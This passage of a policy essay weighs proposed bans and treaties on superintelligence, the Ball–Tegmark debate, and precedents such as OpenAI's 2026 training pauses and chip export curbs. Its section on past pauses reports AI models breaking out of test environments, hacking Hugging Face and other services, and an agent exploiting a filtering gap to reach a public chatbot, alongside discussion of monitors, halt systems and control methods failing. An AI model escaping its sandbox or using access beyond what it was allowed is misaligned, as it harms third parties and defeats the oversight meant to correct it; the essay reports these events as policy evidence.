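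How badly such a treaty would fail depends partly on whether finding better methods also requires more computing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that it does. They study time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In their model, companies that buy more computing also discover better algorithms, so time horizons grow in proportion to computing. They acknowledge that the experimental evidence is limited, and their assumptions rule out AI improving itself explosively through software alone.

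If they are right, a real freeze on computing would slow progress so that methods improved by well under a factor of three each year. But the draft treaty limits the size of each training run and lets companies keep making chips. Without a research ban, a laboratory with a large data center could still run thousands of small experiments. Allowing research would be safer if a treaty also limited the total computing available for experiments.

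### What would continue

Of the five activities in the first section, the draft protects the use of existing models most clearly. People could keep using any model trained before the treaty, including those above the computing limit. Use might grow slowly, because the executive council could cap chip production to stop countries from stockpiling. More seriously, this freedom depends on a judgment from August 2025 that the models of the time could not obviously do much to speed up AI research. The authors say that if a model could substantially automate that research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Models have improved greatly since then, so inspectors might now need to know what people ask them to do, which the authors expect to be much more invasive than checking whether anyone is training a new model.

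Companies could also keep building products. Fine-tuning counts as training, but it usually takes little computing. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A hospital company that fine-tuned such a model on 100 million tokens of medical notes would use 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1% of the amount that requires approval. It could train on about 17 billion tokens before it needed approval and about 170 billion before it broke the law.

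The limits apply to narrow AI too. A weather model trained with less than 10²² FLOP would need no approval, but a larger one would. The technical body could presume approval for activities it considered safe, and let developers exceed 10²⁴ FLOP for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. A carmaker might therefore train a larger model than any new chatbot, as long as neither the United States nor China objected. A successor to AlphaFold 3 would probably qualify for similar treatment, because the draft explicitly encourages AI for drug discovery. Every supercomputer would still need monitoring, whatever its purpose, and nobody would be allowed to design better AI chips.

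The treaty would end the training of larger general models. Companies could still train new models with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, using approved techniques, but these would mostly be weaker than the models already on sale. They could also update an old model with up to 10²³ operations. That would allow training the 100-billion-parameter model on 170 billion more tokens, plenty to teach it about recent events.

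Research into better training methods for general AI would mostly end as well. The treaty would therefore stop most of what the leading AI laboratories do to improve their models, but the critics are wrong that it would stop all AI development. A company that makes money by applying existing models could carry on.

### An earlier draft that reaches existing models

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also starts with a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it forbids countries to allow the "deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above that limit, as well as their development. If governments adopted it unchanged today, they would have to shut down every model above the limit, and anyone with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 would have to delete it. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

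Miotti's draft would start regulation at 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in less than a day. Between the two limits, developers would have to show safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The draft also bans AGI by name, but it doesn't restrict research. Instead, countries would review the limits at least once a year, and he expects them to lower the limits as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the ban would have to start at 10²¹ FLOP after a little over six years. A small company could then break it by running a few chips for a week.

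### Plan A's verified slowdown

*AI 2040*, a scenario the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes a treaty that would let AI development continue. Subtitled "Plan A," it describes what its authors think governments should do. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors call this a "verified slowdown."

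According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the plan begins when both countries declare their computing equipment and the world temporarily stops all new training runs, while people continue to use existing models. *AI 2040 transparency plan* says this stage lasts about six months in 2029 and compares it to the treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Companies then resume training in data centers that both countries can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that the two governments set a ceiling on AI abilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They then use AI systems at that level, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

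Plan A therefore allows the kind of AGI that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. It would hardly feel like a halt to most people, because only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Scher and colleagues would also forbid people to publish dangerous methods, while Plan A would require companies to reveal theirs. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A's rule, which is roughly that everyone can see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, except the model weights. Outsiders could then check companies' safety claims, and neither country would have to guess what the other had discovered. If either government dislikes a line of research, the two discuss it and may agree to ban it.

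Openness would also help anyone who wanted to cheat. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting giant data centers would then not help much. Another commenter replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

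Plan A accepts that some chips would stay hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues are more concerned with the number of missing chips than the percentage. By their figures, a hidden cluster of only 1,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The estimates are compatible, because one such run would not produce superintelligence with today's methods.

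The main disagreement is about how long a treaty would last. Plan A takes a full stop, which it calls "Plan S", seriously. But as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, it says even a well-run version would plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race. Plan A would instead use the time to build more capable AI under supervision and have it help with safety research. It says people should prefer the full stop if they expect the treaty to last, and if they doubt that more capable AI would help enough to justify the danger. Scher and colleagues do doubt this, because the first AGI systems might be unable to solve the safety problem or might not be trustworthy enough to try.

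Plan A would leave more dangerous equipment behind if it collapsed. Countries would keep building data centers during the slowdown, and *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* discusses Tom Davidson's objection that these would be "dry tinder," because a government that abandoned the agreement could quickly use them to build more powerful AI. To address this, the scenario puts China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could take them.

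Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether this would happen fast enough. A delay of a few days could be fatal, and a country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips and fly in troops to defend them. The AI Futures Project's follow-up suggests a version of the plan that mainly limits the supply of computing instead of holding back algorithms, which it expects to be easier to enforce. That version would leave less equipment to misuse, but also less computing for companies to run the models they already sell.

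## The arguments over whether a ban can be kept narrow

As written, each of these proposals allows some AI development, but many critics think the wording matters less than what would happen when a government tried to enforce it. When the Future of Life Institute published its statement in October 2025, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter.

### Shared methods, chips and engineers

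The simplest argument for Krishnan's view is that companies would build superintelligence with the same training methods, chips and engineers they use for ordinary general models, and nobody can be sure beforehand which training run will produce it. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence therefore has to stop companies from training better general models.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, on Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates in November 2025. According to the transcript in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball expected that a ban would in practice allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7, because somebody would decide that GPT-7 was too scary. He described a system that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, was better than anyone at coding and legal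 reasoning, and was speeding up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark feared, but a loosely worded law would ban it anyway.

Some of this is happening sooner than Ball expected. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Ball was right that AI can do work like this without being superintelligent. But Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, took the proof as the clearest sign that superintelligence is coming, and wrote two days later that the hardest part of building it is probably already done. If he is right, a ban would have to stop the next few general models.

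Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply that a ban can spare most of the AI people use. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, they write that people could keep ChatGPT and go on finding uses for it, and that self-driving cars could continue. They would also exempt medical AI if it had adequate oversight and avoided "dangerous generality."

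The ban's proponents concede that ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often" and that the public would miss out on whatever smarter general models might have offered before they became dangerous. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they also say that the ban would cover research on the path to smarter-than-human AI. They therefore agree with the critics that development of larger general models would have to stop, but disagree about whether that amounts to stopping AI.

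Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the range of permitted work would depend on how well inspectors could check it, so drafting a ban narrowly would not be enough to keep it narrow.

Governments have sometimes restricted one use of a technology while allowing another. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tries to keep most countries from getting nuclear weapons but lets them have nuclear power. The talk warns against treating an AI treaty as normal because of such precedents. One difference is that nuclear inspectors can check how enriched uranium is, and most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons makers want about 90%. The number of operations in a training run is a much poorer guide to what a model can do.

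Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, does not promise in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that specialized AI would be safe, though he is sometimes grouped with those who say it would be. He argues that a ban is enforceable because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips: TSMC makes nearly all of them, ASML builds the machines TSMC needs, and Nvidia supplies most of the leading designs. That would help inspectors find the chips, but a hospital's image-reading program may run on the same ones. Like Scher and colleagues, he worries that superintelligence could come to need too little computing for anyone to monitor, perhaps within a few years. He says governments that wait will have to watch many more people.

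Another defense of the narrow reading concerns timing. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) points out that the statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years. If they were right, any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development during that time. Krishnan had said he did not expect even AGI soon.

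This is a good answer to anyone who says both that superintelligence is far away and that banning it would stop today's work. It is less reassuring to people who think superintelligence is close. Mowshowitz reads the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Someone who agrees with Wang could think the next big training run has such a chance.

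### Can anyone show that superintelligence is safe without building it?

Ball's main objection in the debate concerned how a ban would end. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. The prohibition lasts until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely.
2. They can't learn this from theory alone. Somebody has to build at least large parts of the system and test them in a controlled setting.
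3. The prohibition forbids people to build it.
4. So either nobody gathers the evidence and the ban never ends, or governments authorize a special group to do the work.

Ball expected the special group, which he described as "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind." He thought this could be dangerous too. Later in the debate, which Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* also transcribes, he described a future in which a few people control AI, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and most people have little power over their lives. He thought licensing AI would make such a future more likely.

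Ball's objection applies only to a ban meant to be temporary. In an earlier exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever."

Tegmark replied that lawmakers don't need to define superintelligence or ban it by name. They could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that a new system would not cause them. He compared this with drug approval in the United States, where a company has to run clinical trials and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the benefits against the side effects. Simple tools such as translation software would face easy tests, but the tests for superintelligence would be very hard, and Tegmark thought no company could pass them yet.

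His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said a rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would have been foolish because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. He wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is around 10,000 babies worldwide. Very few of them were American because the FDA had refused to approve the drug, which supports his case better than the history he gave.

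Drug approval is still an awkward comparison for the problem Ball raised. A drug company may make a new drug and test it on a few volunteers before the regulator decides whether to allow sales. This works because a bad drug can't do much harm in a laboratory. Tegmark fears that superintelligence could escape control, perhaps before anyone tries to sell it. If so, the regulator has to decide before the company trains the system, when there is nothing to test.

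Tegmark's other example, nuclear reactors, fits better. He said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years before it may start building. But engineers can do that calculation because they understand how reactors work. Miotti quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that we understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

Researchers can do some of the work without building superintelligence. Tegmark said that he and three students had calculated how often one popular control method, in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones, would fail against superintelligence. In their most optimistic scenario, it failed 92% of the time. A regulator could reasonably refuse permission based on that figure. A favorable calculation would be a much weaker reason to grant permission, because it might have left something out.

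Ball's second premise, as he stated it, is too strong because scientists can learn a lot from weaker systems. Some supporters of a ban also don't demand certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* that a literal proof is probably impossible, and Mowshowitz would accept a low enough risk. But someone would still have to build the first superintelligence without having tested one, and a temporary ban needs a rule for who may do so.

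Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid the monopoly by forbidding governments to build superintelligence too, at least in a world like today's. That requires a very long ban, which is hard to keep narrow because the permitted amount of computing has to shrink as training methods improve.

Others have proposed advancing AI in steps. Under Plan A, several companies in different countries would do this at the same time, according to Axios. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal at the end of November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase. Either plan would address Ball's worry about a monopoly, but only by allowing the systems that a ban is meant to prevent.

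The statement's other condition, strong public support, could also keep a ban in place. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But in the institute's polling, as Mowshowitz reports it, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone outside that 5% as opposed to a race.

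### Whether the regulator would stick to catastrophes

Tegmark's approval system might also grow broader, even if Congress wrote the law carefully. Ball illustrated this with a hypothetical law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support that law, but it wouldn't worry him much, because he thought the justices would vote unanimously to release a helpful GPT-7.

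Ball did not believe Congress would stop there. General models threaten many jobs and businesses, and the people affected would want the regulator to consider their interests too. A panel that included union representatives might reject the same GPT-7 because it would put people out of work. Ball thought this could be a bad outcome, even though the job losses were serious.

Tegmark agreed that the process could become very political. He said he would happily start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system won't overthrow the US government. Everything else, he said, could wait for a broader debate.

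His own account of who signed the statement suggests that this would be difficult. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, seemed to him most concerned about losing control of AI. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried about workers who would depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. People with such different reasons for supporting a ban will probably want different tests. Sanders's data center bill already supports Ball's argument to some extent, since safety is only one of its conditions for ending the moratorium.

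Shapira thinks Tegmark and Ball disagree entirely because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI remained unregulated. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though according to Cognitive Revolution, he later said he had made the number up on the spot. These estimates explain why they disagree about whether regulation is worth its drawbacks, but they aren't evidence about whether a regulator would stay within its original job. Someone who put the risk at 25% would have as much reason as Ball to wonder whether it would.

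### The cost in medicine, science and growth

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to the Sanders–Casar bill on the day the sponsors announced it. In a statement from ITIF (2026), its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs, and that a ban on advances would give up much of this. He added that the benefits are "already tangible," while many of the worst risks "remain speculative," so Congress should fund safety research and let development continue.

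The bill includes only a pause for systems short of superintelligence, though Castro wrote as if it would ban all future advances. The public would lose little if the new department took six months to write its rules, but if it took ten years, Castro's description would be close to the truth for general models.

He also did not separate the gains that need a more capable general model from those that don't. The benefits that are already tangible come from existing models, so they don't need a more capable one. A ban on training better models would not stop a law firm from adopting a current model next year.

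Some of the medical gains don't seem to need superintelligence. Tegmark's favorite examples are AlphaFold, which helps researchers find drugs, and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save more than a million lives a year. Their developers trained them for particular jobs. A limit on computing might still affect them, so the treaty by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions for medicine and vehicles.

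Mathematics is a better example for Castro's argument. If governments had frozen general models a few years ago, we would probably still be waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The same may be true of research that combines several fields, where a scientist wants one system that can read the literature, write the software and suggest the next experiment. Ball hoped for a century of scientific progress in a decade or less, which would require general systems well beyond today's.

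The benefit of a smarter model also depends on what is limiting progress. In his column *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama questioned the industry's promises, arguing that AI "can't by itself build a new society." According to You On AI Field Guide's summary of the column, also titled *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the obstacles to growth are often material and social, and more intelligence does not remove them. A model might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether it helped patients live longer. These limits reduce the benefits a ban would give up but do not eliminate them, because a better model would also propose fewer drugs that fail.

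Yudkowsky and Soares would make up for the loss by speeding up progress elsewhere, such as by building more nuclear power plants and letting biochemists do more experiments. They also think the FDA kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones. Oddly, Tegmark uses the FDA as his model for regulating AI. Ball objected that the agency's large trials suit diseases that are much the same in everyone, while cancer patients may need treatments designed for them individually.

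Tegmark said that waiting 20 years for superintelligence would be much better than rushing and getting it wrong. A rough calculation shows what that depends on. Suppose that superintelligence, if it went well, would prevent a million deaths a year. A 20-year delay would then cost 20 million lives. There are about 8 billion people alive, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than

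20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25%

If superintelligence would prevent ten million deaths a year, the figure rises to 2.5%. The delay is not worthwhile in either case on Ball's estimate of 0.01%, but it is well worthwhile on Tegmark's. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger. The calculation also assumes that the 20-year delay would remove the danger, which a ban that collapsed after five years would not do.

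Castro's last point was that China would continue developing advanced AI if the United States stopped. This is a strong objection to a ban in one country, and even Mowshowitz's side mostly wants an international one. Tegmark answered that there are two races. One is for economic and military strength, which a country wins with powerful tools it can control. The other is to release a system nobody can control, and he thought the Chinese Communist Party valued control too much to allow that. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, that any government that understood the danger would want to join a treaty. But governments may come to understand the danger at different times, and Castro's objection holds until they all do.

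### Banning something nobody has invented

The online magazine Persuasion published Miotti's call for a treaty in June 2026. It then published a reply, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist."

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, has for years made a similar argument by comparing superintelligence to jet engines. Nobody could have written sensible safety rules for jet engines in 1920, because nobody had yet designed one that worked. A law against them would have given engineers no guidance on what to avoid, and a law against anything that might lead to them could have stopped most aircraft research. LeCun thinks superintelligence is in the same position, since it will need kinds of AI that don't exist yet.

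But lawmakers can sometimes ban a result without knowing how anyone would achieve it. A government in 1920 could have outlawed aircraft that flew faster than 500 miles an hour, and the law wouldn't have affected any pilot for about 20 years. If LeCun is right about how far off superintelligence is, a law that banned only the finished system would be just as harmless today. His argument is much stronger against limits on chips or training runs, which would restrict current work even if that work was never going to lead to superintelligence.

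LeCun used jets to make a different point in Seoul in October 2026. According to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He expects AI to improve gradually in different fields, giving people time to find and fix faults, and does not expect a system that can dominate humanity to appear suddenly. Forlini (2026) summarizes his view of the risk in the title *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

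In his debate with Ball, Tegmark answered that learning from accidents works only when people survive them. Drivers died before governments required seat belts, but the car was still worth having. Nobody would let companies sell hydrogen bombs and wait for the first mistake before setting rules. Whether AI is more like cars or bombs depends on how suddenly it could become dangerous, so LeCun's argument rests mostly on his belief that progress will be gradual.

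His evidence for it may also count against it. He said in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already built up, "except" in mathematics and software development. Those are two of the main skills AI researchers use. If AI improves fastest at the work of improving AI, progress may not stay gradual.

LeCun also objects to restrictions on models that already exist. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that LeCun compared the order to banning the printing press. According to Miotti, it forced Anthropic to disable both models. This shows that a restriction aimed at some users can also take the product away from others, though the order was unrelated to a ban on superintelligence.

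### Would investors still pay for today's AI?

Even if a ban left existing models legal, it might damage the companies that run them. Investors fund AI companies partly because they expect much better models later. If those models were illegal, some investors would leave, and companies might no longer be able to afford the data centers and staff behind current products.

The argument confuses the cost of running the current model with the cost of developing the next one. A company might earn $10 billion a year from its current model while spending $6 billion to run it and $9 billion to develop its successor. It would lose $5 billion a year and need investors to cover the gap. If the law forbade the next model, the company could stop developing it and make a profit of $4 billion a year. Its shares might still collapse, because investors had paid for something much bigger. Customers could still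 keep using the current model, since even someone who bought the company out of bankruptcy would have a reason to run it.

A company that spent more on serving its customers than they paid would have to raise prices or close. Competition could also reduce profits at the profitable companies, because none could gain an advantage with a better general model and customers would look for the cheapest. Customers would benefit at first, but there would be less money for new data centers.

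Tegmark argued that regulation would redirect investment instead of ending it. He estimated that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, whereas drug companies spend far more on clinical trials because a drug that passes can earn a fortune. He argued that AI companies would likewise compete to be the first to meet the new standards.

That is plausible for a regulator like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, which could eventually approve larger models. It is much less plausible for superintelligence itself under a ban with no end date, since drug companies pay for trials only because they have a fair chance of approval. OpenAI's investors would have particular cause for concern because, according to Miotti, Altman has called the company "before anything else … a superintelligence research company."

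OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for limits on superintelligent AI, as Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reported on December 1, but this doesn't show that they could tolerate a ban. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI may surpass people, so their investors could still expect models much better than those now on sale.

A ban would therefore hurt some businesses much more than others. A company that adapts an existing model for accountants could do well, because no better general model would make its product obsolete. A laboratory that had borrowed heavily to build data centers for the next training run might fail.

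## What past pauses and restrictions show

Companies and governments have sometimes stopped one part of a technology and left the rest alone. These precedents are useful because much of the argument about a ban's side effects is prediction. The closest are two pauses at OpenAI in 2026.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When it announced the pause on August 18, the two weeks were over, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

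Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's pause, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI restarted the paused work after it had better isolated its research systems, tested them against attack and extended its monitoring. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers.

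A second restriction began on August 7, when OpenAI found signs that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The company allowed work on Astra only in more secure systems, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many Astra and hacking-related jobs were still waiting 11 days later.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows where the chips went. In the week after August 7, the computing assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the drop. If A is the computing Astra-class models had before and B is what the other models had, then:

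0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the total before the restriction, and the total fell by only about 2%.

When OpenAI restricted one model, its other models got more computing. This is some evidence against the argument that AI projects must stop together because they share chips and engineers. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants a ban to slow AI down, because researchers used the spare chips to train something else. The figures cover only one week at one company, which had plenty of other models to work on.

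Customers also waited only briefly for Astra. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards. The company released it two days later, less than four weeks after the restriction began.

The pause in September was broader. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, on September 25, announced a pause in all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also stopped using those models with tools internally.

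北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models kept working normally while OpenAI paused frontier model training. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and trying harder to break its own defenses. It resumed on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, but abandoned the run that had caused the trouble.

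Frontier training at OpenAI now has no live internet access. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* says a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also wants developers to write a structured argument that a large reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says such arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. OpenAI judged for itself when it was ready to restart. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in its internal system.

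The two pauses show that a company can stop training its best models without turning off its products. But the first lasted two weeks and the second about one. OpenAI kept its staff, data centers and income, and investors had good reason to expect the work to resume. We can't infer from these pauses whether OpenAI could have kept its researchers or paid for its data centers if the law had banned its next model indefinitely.

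In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the first pause and argued that a laboratory should get enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. OpenAI did something close to this and expects to do it again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A company can accept a safety standard much more easily if it can meet it in a fortnight than if nobody knows how to meet it.

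Even a short restriction can take engineers away from product work. Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But 北京商报 reports that Anthropic suspended nonessential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its models escaped from tests.

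### Chinese developers with fewer chips

Limits on chips have lasted much longer. The United States first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. These rules make computing scarcer for everything a Chinese company does, as Sanders's data center bill would in the United States, but they don't forbid any kind of model.

Chinese companies kept releasing new general models despite American limits on chip exports, partly by using their chips more efficiently. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the base model for DeepSeek-R1 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with those limits. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Chinese models were catching up with American ones by July 2026.

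Chinese companies also got around the limits. They bought smuggled chips, and they could legally rent good ones in other countries. On November 19, 2026, the US government began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

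Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It usually leaves six months between major releases. Moonshot expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The new US chip rule could delay that release until early 2027 or later, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026).

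If Moonshot is right, it would still release half as many major models after losing its main source of computing. But this is the company's private expectation, and the press reported it only a week after the rule took effect.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays to both the chip rule and new obstacles to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for outsiders to do this with their models. Nobody has separated the two effects, so we can't tell from the delays how much a given cut in computing power slows the release of a new model.

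A ban on large training runs would affect customers differently than a chip shortage does. Chinese companies have to divide a limited supply of chips between training and serving users. If the law banned the largest training runs but let companies keep their chips, they would have more computing power for their users, at least until the chips wore out.

### Nuclear tests and modified crops

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an example of a ban that stayed narrow. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to set off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. They could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders. The US Department of Energy's list, *United States Nuclear Tests*, shows that about two-thirds of American tests took place after 1963.

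The treaty did not cover nuclear power stations, and many more were built. *50 Years of Nuclear Energy* (2004), by the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts the world's nuclear capacity at less than 1 gigawatt in 1960, about 100 in the late 1970s and about 300 in the late 1980s.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground, where compliance was harder to verify. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test by collecting its fallout, but instruments could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and the governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Norris and Kristensen, 2013) shows that the number of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s.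 Similarly, a ban on superintelligence that is narrow enough to allow most AI development may leave much of the danger in place.

The treaty did stop at least one peaceful project. Engineers in California had been designing Orion, a spacecraft propelled by small nuclear bombs exploding behind it. The treaty forbids any nuclear explosion in space, whatever its purpose. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked on Orion, wrote in *Death of a Project* (1965) that the blame for ending it was shared by the treaty's supporters, the Defense Department, the leaders of NASA and other scientists. The model treaty's exceptions for medicine and vehicles are meant to avoid such losses.

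Europe's rules on genetically modified crops had wider effects. In June 1999 five countries, including France and Denmark, said they would block approval of new modified crops until the European Union had rules for labeling and tracing them. The EU approved none between October 1998 and May 2004. Like the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, this pause in approvals was meant to last only until regulators had written rules. It lasted more than five years.

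The moratorium applied to commercial approvals, so scientists could still apply to run field trials. But applications fell by 76% after 1998, according to *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe* (Lheureux, Libeau-Dulos and colleagues, 2003), an industry survey for the European Commission. About three in five of the private companies that answered had canceled research projects on genetically modified organisms in the previous four years.

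The moratorium was only partly responsible for the commercial decline. Many European shoppers did not want modified food, and companies also gave this as a reason for canceling projects. The same reluctance contributed to the political opposition. Not all companies came back when approvals resumed. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in much of Europe.

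Even so, the damage was mostly confined to agriculture. Denmark was one of the five countries that blocked new crops, but the Danish company Novo Nordisk kept making insulin with genetically modified yeast.

The difference probably has a lot to do with money. A power company can sell electricity without anyone testing bombs in the air. A seed company runs field trials because it hopes to sell the seeds, so a trial is worth much less if it can't sell them. Under a ban on larger general models, a company that serves customers with existing models would be more like the power company, and research into better training methods would be more like the field trials. Some of that research would continue because it also improves small models, but companies would have less reason to pay for it even where it was legal.

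### How much better could existing models get?

A ban on new general models would do less damage if people could keep getting much more out of existing ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average.

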